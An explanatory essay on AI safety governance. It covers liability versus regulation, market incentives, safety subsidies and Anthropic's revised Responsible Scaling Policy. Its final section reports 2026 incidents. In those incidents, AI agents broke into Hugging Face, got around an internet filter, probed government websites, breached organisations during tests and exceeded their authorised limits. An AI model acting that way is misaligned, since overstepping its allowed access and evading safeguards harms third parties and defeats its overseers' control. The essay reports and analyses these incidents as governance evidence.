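# Government oversight and company incentives in AI safety

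## Why companies and regulators each fall short on AI safety

Governments use laws, lawsuits and agreements to try to make AI companies limit the harm their systems could do. They mainly target frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies decide how much to spend on testing, safeguards and security while competing for customers and capital. Governments want them to spend more, but depend on them for much of what anyone knows about the risks. Judging a rule therefore requires considering how it affects companies' incentives, meaning what they gain or lose by taking care.

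Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads a team studying the internal structure of AI models, described the problem in similar terms at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, during the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. Anthropic published the speech as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026). Olah said that every frontier lab, including Anthropic, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He named the pressure to stay commercially viable and at the research frontier, geopolitical pressure, and pride and ambition. Because sincere people feel these pressures too, he asked religious communities, civil society, scholars and governments to watch the labs closely and to supply "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". He did not propose a specific law, regulator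 or penalty.

That omission fed some suspicion. Infobae's *Anthropic le pidió al Papa que critique a la industria de IA* (2026) offers a generous reading, in which Olah believes what he says, and a less generous one, in which a company that expects outside supervision would rather have it from the Pope than from the European Commission. Infobae suggests both could be true. Tangermann, in *Anthropic Cofounder Travels to Vatican, Tells Pope They’re Finding “Unsettling” Things Inside AI Models*, complains that Anthropic is inconsistent in building technology it calls potentially dangerous while asking for more oversight. Neither writer disputes that the incentives exist. But a critic who can only criticise affects a company's reputation and not its other incentives, so it matters where exactly those incentives go wrong.

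### Why a company spends too little

When a company's decision imposes costs on people outside the company, economists call those costs externalities. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a developer whose researchers prompt a model to write a sophisticated computer worm as a test. The worm escapes the test environment and damages property on millions of machines. When the developer decides how much to spend on containment, it weighs the price of containment against what an accident would cost the company itself. It considers the machine owners' losses only if the law or fear for its reputation makes it do so.

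In principle, the owners of the machines could pay the developer to be more careful. Steven Shavell, a Harvard professor of law and economics, gives the standard example in his survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005). If a factory's smoke does $1,000 of damage and a $100 scrubber would stop it, the neighbour should be willing to pay for the scrubber. Such bargains fail when there are many victims, when they cannot know in advance who will injure them, or when they do not know they are at risk. All three conditions apply to the owners.

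Competition makes it more expensive to delay a release for safety testing. If a thorough test takes two months, a developer that runs it alone may lose customers to a rival that does not wait. Much of that loss is not a loss to society, because the rival earns the money instead, but the company still bears it. Each developer might therefore accept the test if all the others had to run it too, but refuse to be the only one. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of a contagion effect, in which one company's irresponsible practices weaken the others' reasons to be careful. They infer this effect from competitive pressure and do not measure it. If they are right, a precaution required of every developer costs each of them less than the same precaution taken alone.

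The last difficulty is that a company may be unable to pay in full for the harm it causes, even where the law requires it to. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Even a large company can be judgment-proof, because what matters is the size of the harm relative to its assets. A developer that would be bankrupt after paying $10 billion has as much to lose in court from a $10 billion disaster as from a $50 billion one, so it has no financial reason to take the extra care that the worse disaster calls for.

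### Why a regulator cannot simply set the right level

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows how government safety standards can go wrong when the regulator knows less than the companies. In the model, each company knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how harm varies across companies. The regulator has to set one standard for all of them, and its best choice is the level that would suit a company of average risk. Companies that pose less risk than average then spend too much on care, and companies that pose more spend too little. A single testing rule for all frontier developers would have the same flaw.

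Asking companies for the missing information helps only partly, because they know more than regulators but not everything a good safety standard would need. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a developer may avoid investigating or documenting a risk for fear that the record will later help someone suing it. The knowledge may also not exist yet. Olah said in Rome that engineers understand an airplane because they designed every part of it, whereas AI models "are grown" and remain mysterious in important ways to the people who train them.

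The speed of technological change makes this worse. A regulator has to write requirements before harm occurs and keep rewriting them as the technology changes, and van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that it can always keep up. Requirements written for one generation of models may not cover what the next can do. Enforcement also costs money every year, whether or not anything goes wrong, and some breaches are hard to detect from outside. An agency that relies on companies for its expertise may also drift towards serving their interests, which is known as regulatory capture.

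### Rules before harm and lawsuits after it

If companies left alone take too little care and regulators know too little to prescribe it, the law can instead make whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. This liability takes two main forms. Strict liability makes defendants pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, while negligence makes them pay only if they took less than reasonable care. US courts apply negligence to most activities and reserve strict liability for a few especially dangerous ones, such as the use of explosives. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably be added to that list, but point out that courts are reluctant to expand it.

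Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability with regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He wrote about accidents and pollution, but the factors also apply well to AI.

Liability lets companies choose their own precautions, which is usually an advantage because they know their business best. A frontier developer certainly knows its models better than an agency does. But in an extension of Shavell's formal model, the regulator knows something about the harm that companies do not, and regulation then works better if companies underestimate the danger. Intelligence about hostile groups might give a government this kind of knowledge. The threat of a lawsuit also depends on a company's own estimate of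 the risk, so it has the least effect on a company that wrongly believes its model is safe. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare the result to the winner's curse in auctions, where the most optimistic bidder wins and overpays. Similarly, the developers most eager to release may be those that judge their models safest, whether or not the models are safe.

When the possible harm is large, a defendant's limited ability to pay is a strong argument for regulation. Shavell's examples are collapsing dams and nuclear accidents. For AI, van der Merwe and colleagues consider catastrophes that kill thousands of people, and they add that judges sometimes limit damages because they think enormous liability is unfair. Compulsory insurance could increase the money available for damages. These concerns matter little for a harm of $50 million, because a large developer can pay that much.

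The chance that a developer will escape a lawsuit is another reason to regulate. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. There may also be a company that modified the model, an internet service and a user between the developer and the victim, and each can blame the others. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not the cause of the harm. If malicious code is equally likely to have come from any of three developers' models, each developer has only a one-in-three chance of being the cause, so none is liable. Courts have sometimes instead made each defendant pay in proportion to the probability that it was the cause, a remedy discussed in Shavell's survey. That would not help with election interference or damage to public information, where there may be no injured person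 who can sue.

Liability's natural advantage over regulation is its lower administrative cost, because courts act only after harm, whereas a regulator has to check careful and careless companies alike. This advantage is probably smaller for frontier AI than for most activities. Regulators would have only a handful of developers to inspect, and a lawsuit over the inner workings of a model would need expensive experts. The lawsuit would also be slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that it often takes several years or even decades to get from filing a claim to final judgment, by which time the model would be obsolete.

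### A worked example

Shavell's formal model reduces a company's decision under strict liability to one expression. The company chooses its spending on care, x, to make this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as spending x rises; q is the chance that the company has to answer for the harm in court; h is the harm; and y is the most that the company can pay. The formula uses the smaller of h and y because nobody can collect more than the company has. Society's total is x + p(x) × h.

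A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue can lose at most $10 billion in court. A $200 million precaution would cut the chance of a $50 billion harm from 2% to 1%.

| Expected loss | Without the precaution | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1,000 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Company, if courts always hold it responsible | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
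| Company, if courts do so half the time | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |

The precaution costs $200 million and gives society an expected benefit of $500 million, so it is well worth buying. But the company would save only $100 million in expectation, or $50 million if courts held it responsible only half the time, so it declines. Even if courts always held it responsible, the company would need to have $20 billion at stake for the precaution to pay for itself. If the precaution also delayed a release and rivals took 5% of the year's turnover, the company would lose a further $1 billion in sales, five times the price of the precaution.

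Under a negligence rule, a company that takes the precaution spends $200 million and owes nothing if the accident happens anyway, provided a court would regard the precaution as part of reasonable care. A company that skips it faces a 2% chance of losing $10 billion, an expected loss of $200 million, so the two choices cost the same. Shavell's survey makes the general point that negligence can preserve the incentive to take care until a company's assets fall well below the harm. But if courts would find the company responsible only half the time, the expected loss from skipping the precaution falls to $100 million, and the company declines it again. And a company that does take reasonable care leaves the remaining $500 million of expected harm with the victims, so it has too little reason to consider whether it should release the model at all.

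A regulator could order the precaution and fine a company that skips it. Under strict liability, if courts held the company liable every time it caused harm, taking the precaution would still leave it $100 million worse off, so a fine of slightly more than that would be enough if it were sure to be imposed. If inspectors caught only one breach in four, the fine would have to exceed $400 million. If the regulator picked a precaution that didn't reduce the risk, the order would waste $200 million.

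Shavell's survey also considers a tax equal to expected harm. The developer in this example would owe $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it. It could afford either amount, and it would pay for the precaution to get the lower tax. But setting the tax requires knowing the 2% and 1% risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe the magnitude of catastrophic AI risks as deeply uncertain, and a tax authority would know these numbers no better than a safety regulator would.

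Shavell's main conclusion is that using regulation and liability together is generally better than using either alone. He illustrates it with companies whose possible harm is spread evenly from $10,000 to $100,000. With regulation alone, the best single standard is $86.12 of spending on care. If the companies have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, the best standard drops to $70, because the threat of suit leads most of them to spend more than that anyway. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of suit, the best standard is again $86.12 and liability adds nothing. The invented AI developer, whose $10 billion is a fifth of the possible harm, looks more like the companies with $60,000. It will probably take only the care that the regulator requires against a disaster of that size. For harms that it can pay for in full, the threat of suit still gives it a reason to do more.

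Similarly, van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation if they could have only one, but they would prefer to have liability as well. How the two should fit together is less settled. By default, a company that obeys every regulation can still lose a negligence case, which keeps pressure on it to do more than the minimum. In *Litigation and Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) find that when courts as well as regulators make errors, it can be efficient for regulation to displace lawsuits. Whether this holds for AI depends on how good the regulatory standard is and who wrote it.

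Governments and companies have tried or proposed these tools:

- Voluntary commitments: a developer writes its own safety rules and promises to follow them.
- Disclosure duties: the law makes a developer publish or report its risks, safeguards and safety incidents.
- Audits: an outside body checks whether a developer meets a stated standard, which may be the developer's own.
- Powers to fine and stop: an authority penalises a breach or keeps a model off the market.
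- Liability: a court makes a developer pay for harm, or put it right.
- Liability protection: a developer that meets stated conditions gains a defence against lawsuits, often called a safe harbor.
- Insurance: an insurer takes over part of the possible loss and may charge careless developers more.
- A single national rule: federal law displaces state laws, which lawyers call preemption.

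## How far customers and competition pay for safety

Even before a government uses any of these tools, a company has some reason to spend on safety, because customers who suffer from an AI system's mistakes may pay more for one that makes fewer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how strong this incentive is. In the model, one provider trains an AI system and sells access to several competing firms that use it in their own products, for example travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. An agency whose chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking may lose business or pay a penalty, so it has a reason to want a safer chatbot. In the basic version of the model, the provider bears none of these losses and gains from safety only because it can charge the agencies more.

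### The provider, the firms and the cost of accidents

The companies make their decisions in four stages:

1. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety training, which benefits every firm.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm chooses how much further safety training to pay for, which benefits only that firm.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

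Everyone looks ahead to the later stages, so Tsoy solves the last one first and works backwards. Safety enters through a firm's cost for each unit that it produces:

c = a + b/n^β

Here c is the unit cost, excluding the access fee, and n is the effective amount of safety training data. The term a is the unit cost after perfect training, including the cost of any accidents that training cannot prevent. The term b is the extra accident cost when n is 1, and β measures how quickly more data reduces it. A firm's own data count in full towards n, while the provider's data count for less because they are less relevant to any one firm's work.

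If β is 0.5 and b is $10, the formula gives these costs:

| Safety data points (n) | Accident cost per unit (b/n^β) | Saving from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.00 | |
| 200 | $0.71 | $0.29 |
| 400 | $0.50 | $0.21 |
| 800 | $0.35 | $0.15 |

Each doubling cuts the accident cost by about 29%, but it requires twice as much new data as the doubling before and saves less money. Reducing the cost to a tenth would take a hundred times as much data. A firm therefore stops when another data point would cost more than it saves, which happens when n reaches

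(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of a data point and A is the profit that the firm loses when its unit cost rises by $1. If the provider's training has already covered part of this target, the firm buys only the rest. Up to that point the provider's spending saves the firms money without making their products any safer. Only a provider that goes past the firms' target on its own raises the total.

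### What competition adds

Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the profit of the industry as a whole. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. In a market of five firms that sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones), the formulas imply that each firm aims for about 2.4 times as much safety data as the industry would choose collectively. Industry profit leaves out harm to consumers, so this extra investment isn't necessarily too much for the public.

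This looks like the opposite of the contagion of carelessness that van der Merwe and colleagues fear. The difference is that safety training in Tsoy's model doesn't delay a product or make it less useful, so no firm can get ahead by skipping it. Tsoy's result also doesn't mean that more competitors always bring more safety, because each additional firm reduces the others' sales, and a firm with fewer sales gains less from a lower unit cost.

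The provider may invest too little. Suppose a $60 investment would make the firms $100 better off in total, but the provider could capture only half of that gain through higher fees. The provider would lose $10, so it would refuse, even though it and the firms together would be $40 better off. The firms would be willing to pay another $20 to make the investment happen, but they negotiate separately, and only after the provider has decided what to spend. Tsoy suggests that a government could solve this problem by subsidising the provider and recovering part of the money through taxes on the firms that benefit.

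### When a minimum standard helps and when it backfires

A government could instead require a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model, a minimum for the firms' products has no effect if the firms already exceed it. A higher minimum makes the firms invest more, and the provider invests at least as much as before. A minimum for the provider also never reduces total investment, and a moderate one can increase the industry's profit. In the example above, a rule requiring the $60 investment would cost the provider $10 and leave the firms $50 better off. Stricter minimums eventually reduce profits and may lead the firms to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market. These results assume perfect enforcement, with fines large enough that nobody breaks the rule.

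Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak minimum can make products less safe. In the simplest version of their model, a provider raises safety from zero to some level and a single firm then raises it further. Each pays the square of the distance it covers, so going twice as far costs four times as much. Their combined revenue equals the final level of safety. If they share it equally, the formulas give these results:

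| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the firm's product |
|---|---|---|
| Safety after the provider's work | 0.25 | 0 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Provider's profit | 0.1875 | 0.2450 |
| Firm's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 |

If the provider did nothing, the product would end up at 0.25 without the rule, because the firm adds the same amount whatever the provider does. The rule makes the firm raise the product to 0.49, which still leaves it a tiny profit. The provider can therefore stop investing and still collect half the revenue. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum just below the unregulated level has this effect for any division of revenue that gives both a share.

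Laufer and colleagues also find that safety rules for both companies can benefit both. With a minimum of 0.5 for the provider and 1.0 for the firm, final safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each company would benefit from the other's extra effort but cannot rely on a promise to make it, so both gain when the rules require it. The researchers think this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

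Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier paper's simplified costs and how it treats competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, the firms make up for a provider that does too little even without a rule, so a weak minimum gives the provider no new opportunity to do less. The provider also negotiates its fee after investing, and the firms will pay less for a system that leaves them more work. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the companies agree on shares beforehand, so the provider keeps its share whatever it does. Neither paper tests its assumptions against real contracts. The danger is greatest with a weak rule that covers only the companies building on someone else's AI. Both papers give more encouraging results for rules that also bind the provider.

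Tsoy analyzes only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks. The cost formula works only if errors are common enough for a company to see them become rarer as it adds data, and a company has no such record for a disaster that has never happened.

### What buyers pay for

The cost b includes only what the firm itself loses through lost business or penalties, so it leaves out externalities such as the damage malware does to strangers. With β at 0.5, the formula implies that a firm bearing only a tenth of the preventable accident cost would aim for about a fifth as much safety data as a firm bearing all of it, and would cause roughly twice as many preventable accidents. A firm that bore none of the cost would buy no data. Even a customer who cares about strangers has little reason to pay extra for safety, because one purchase barely changes the risk and the customer usually cannot check the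 safeguards.

Making the provider pay instead of the firms would not solve this. In an extension of the model, Tsoy finds that when the existing costs are split differently, the provider raises its access fee to compensate and nothing else changes. But charging companies for harm that none of them paid for before increases investment, provided training can prevent most of that harm.

Companies seem to respond to problems that customers notice themselves, such as sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In an experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants found a more sycophantic system slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a future task. These effects are small, but they suggest that making current systems more flattering would not win customers.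 The paper interprets them as a sign that companies may already have matched the level of sycophancy users prefer.

Trust is a weaker guide to what people buy. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American users by the company Profound. Among people who ranked both assistants, 59% trusted Anthropic's Claude more than ChatGPT, but only 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant, while 58% had ChatGPT. Lack of familiarity may explain part of the gap, since people who had used Claude trusted it far more than people who had only heard of it. In a choice between hypothetical subscriptions, users would pay the most, $11.20 a month, to protect their own privacy by stopping human reviewers from reading their conversations.

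Businesses seem willing to pay for quality. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) finds that capabilities matter more than cost to businesses that build Claude into their own software. *State of AI* (2026) finds that on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. It attributes the popularity of some expensive models to users' willingness to pay for better reasoning and reliability. Many customers of services that host openly available models put speed first when they can choose how to route their requests. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds performance-driven strategies in 77.1% of default settings, though it warns against generalising to all users.

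A travel agency that pays for reliability probably also gets fewer harmful mistakes. But these figures don't separate safety from other kinds of quality, and none of them shows a business paying to protect anyone outside the transaction. The evidence that business buyers choose safer models is therefore indirect at best.

People answer differently when the question is about public policy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 14,239 people to choose between ways of governing AI. Making safety the objective raised the chance that they chose a proposal by 12.5 percentage points, while putting technology companies in charge lowered it by 2.9 points. Respondents didn't have to pay for the proposals they chose, so this doesn't show what anyone would pay for safety. Still, people may prefer a rule because it makes everyone else pay too, and developers may prefer one for the same reason.

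### Paying companies to be safer

Governments could also add to what the market pays for safety. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues for such rewards using the history of seat belts. In 1956 Ford offered belts for an extra $9 as part of a safety campaign championed by its executive Robert McNamara. The campaign gave Ford no competitive advantage, and Henry Ford II reportedly complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars". In 1959 Volvo made the three-point belt standard and let its competitors use the design, nine years before federal law required belts in new American cars. Volvo went on to build one of the best-known brands in the industry.

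Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, takes this to show that safety can sell and that policy can help it sell. But a seat belt protects the people in the car, including the buyer. The closest equivalent in AI is a chatbot that doesn't mislead its own users. Safeguards against malware are more like a car design that protects pedestrians. Volvo's success also didn't remove the need for a law.

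Arbel has reasons beyond Volvo for favoring rewards. He argues that mandates face strong political resistance in the United States, while tax credits and purchasing preferences impose no compliance costs on companies. He also thinks regulators don't yet know enough to write good mandates, and that rewards could pay for the missing research. He hopes rewards would also strengthen the people inside each company who already push for safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry set up its own body to promote professional safety norms before regulators wrote them into rules.

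He proposes four approaches:

| Approach | What the government would offer | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate incentives | Tax credits for developers' safety research | The Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded research on rare diseases |
| Demand-side incentives | Tax credits for customers who buy certified AI services | Tax credits for energy-efficient appliances and vehicles |
| Market guarantees | Priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data | Federal purchasing of COVID-19 vaccines |
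| Prestige | A presidential medal and a public safety ranking | The Baldrige award for quality |

A research credit lowers the cost of safety work, but it may not lead companies to prevent harms that customers don't feel. In Tsoy's formula, making data cheaper increases a firm's investment only if b is above zero. If a company gains nothing from preventing a harm, a 20% credit still leaves it paying 80% of the cost for no return. Even if courts always held the developer in the earlier $200 million example responsible, it would need the government to cover half the price.

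Arbel replies that a credit is meant to influence where a rich company spends its next dollar. He points out that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time and, by his account, provided only 1% to 2%. He concedes that safety research is hard to tell apart from work that makes AI more capable, and he would rely on audits to distinguish them. He doubts that companies would go to much trouble to divert modest subsidies to capabilities work, since they already have strong reasons to invest in it. But even without diverting anything, a company could claim the credit for safety research it would have done anyway, and the government would get no additional safety for its money.

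A credit for customers who buy certified AI services is more likely to protect outsiders, because certification can require safeguards that customers wouldn't pay for themselves. With a 10% credit, a business that spends $1 million a year on AI would save $100,000 by choosing a certified service, whether or not it cares about malware. Foreign developers would have the same reason as domestic ones to get certified. Usage on OpenRouter varies little with price, which suggests that a 10% discount might have little effect. But that comparison covers models of very different quality, and customers might respond more to price when choosing between two similar ones.

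Governments could address these harms more directly through their purchasing, since they have reason to care about people who will never buy an AI service. They could refuse to buy from developers that lack good safeguards against misuse. Their influence would depend on how much business they could offer, and their agencies might prefer to use it to get cheaper or less restricted systems.

Rewarding safety with prestige costs much less. Arbel cites a US workplace safety programme whose participants have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, but safer workplaces are also more likely to qualify for it. He considers prestige hard to fake, but notes that many safety tests largely track general capability, so a ranking based on them could honour the most powerful model rather than the safest.

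The benefit of a subsidy may also depend on who receives it. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which models developers racing to build a new AI system, finds that it is typically better to subsidise the more cautious developer if its competitor sees almost no risk of disaster. When the developers' views of the risk are closer, the right choice is unclear.

A developer that expects to earn more by releasing early can turn down any of these rewards. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) also proposes taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers and using the money for public safety programmes. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes penalties for companies that do not comply. Both measures would require an authority with the power to decide which developers are unsafe.

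## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House Accord

A company can also limit itself by making a public promise. Unless a law enforces the promise, the company will keep it only as long as breaking it would cost more than keeping it. If the company broke it, employees who joined because of the promise might leave, customers might lose trust, and rivals might drop matching promises. Suppose those losses came to $500 million. If keeping the promise meant a delay that cost $300 million, the company would keep it, but it would not if the delay cost $2 billion. Such promises are therefore weakest when a delay is most expensive, unless rivals delay too.

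Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks these pressures can make a whole industry safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". He admits that this approach works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes the recruiting story but worries that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic.

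### The pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), for models that reached certain capability levels, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the promise in May 2025, describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

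The policy seems to have changed what Anthropic built. To meet the third level, ASL-3, the company developed classifiers that screen users' requests and a model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy describes their cost as reasonable (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. Anthropic counts this as a success, though nobody knows what the two companies would have done without its example.

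But Anthropic could also change the standard it had to meet without any outside body's agreement. The month it activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not need to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued, perhaps correctly, that the few employees capable of such a theft did not significantly affect the risk.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In an appendix, Anthropic now says it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies only if it has developed or will imminently develop a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The duty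 lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

The appendix covers two other situations, but none in which a close rival is careless:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No rival will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, while its lead lasts |
| Every rival at that level can make such an argument | To match or exceed the rivals' safety, delaying if necessary |
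| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A rival at that level has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. That happens if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the speed of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, two years of that progress would happen in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

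### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main reason for changing the policy is competition. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company that would accept a two-month test if its rivals had to run it too faces the same problem. Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

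Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but these ambiguous results made a weak case for action. Anthropic adds that the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, and that one company might never be able to implement the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND describes its own highest standard for protecting models against state hackers as "currently not possible".

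Critics reply that a promise means little if the company can drop it under competitive pressure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But he accepts that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

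Karnofsky's point fairly answers the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it makes the original pledge look weaker. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes the old policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Employees or rivals who relied on that commitment had to hope Anthropic wouldn't revise it when keeping it became expensive.

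The new policy also changes what happens when Anthropic is unsure. Under the old policy, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Now it must delay only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead of its rivals, or strong evidence that every rival at that level has strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. Because companies keep their unreleased models secret, Anthropic will usually be unsure what its rivals are doing and so be free to proceed.

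In exchange, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, and it released its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Anthropic also publishes nonbinding safety goals. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met one of them in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic set that goal and judged the result itself, and meeting it didn't require holding back a model.

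### Later revisions and the November threshold

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the pledge. In the 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix doesn't require it. One revision let the Trust demand outside reviews of risk reports and veto the choice of reviewers. Another narrowed the group of employees who see completely unredacted reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

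The July version also changed the threshold for automated research. The threshold is not crossed if AI only keeps progress at its usual speed when it would otherwise have slowed to half that speed. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect AI progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating, and steady progress is not evidence of that.

Anthropic may since have crossed even this threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that the company activated part of its policy in November, just before selling shares to the public. It also cites a claim by CASRAI, a research administration organisation, that Anthropic changed its share prospectus to say it "has met" its threshold for accelerated AI development, where it had earlier said it "may imminently meet" it. Techkoll is a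 Swedish site that uses AI to write its articles, so this is weak evidence for the exact wording.

If the report is right, Anthropic must now get an outside review whenever a risk report on such a model leaves out important information. It must delay development only if it also has clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up, or if every rival at that level is safer. Investors can also sue a company over misleading statements in its prospectus, which gives it a legal reason to be candid. This protects investors, but not necessarily people the models might harm.

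### What companies gave up in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, 2026, *Path to Astra*).

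In September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traces the decision to an agent that got around an internet filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters (September 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

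*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped its outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

These pauses could reflect conscience, fear of lawsuits or public pressure. All three would explain OpenAI's first pause. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, an injured company could sue, and OpenAI's staff had good reason to worry about what the agents might do next. Anthropic's pause is no easier to interpret, because it also followed public incidents with identifiable victims.

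The shelved release is a little more informative. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests, and the decision became public through a newspaper report, so it doesn't look like a publicity exercise. But by then OpenAI faced a Senate investigation over Hugging Face, and another incident would have been damaging. Customers also have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions, so ordinary concern for the product could explain the decision. The delay may have been short, since Techkoll lists a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as launching on 17 November.

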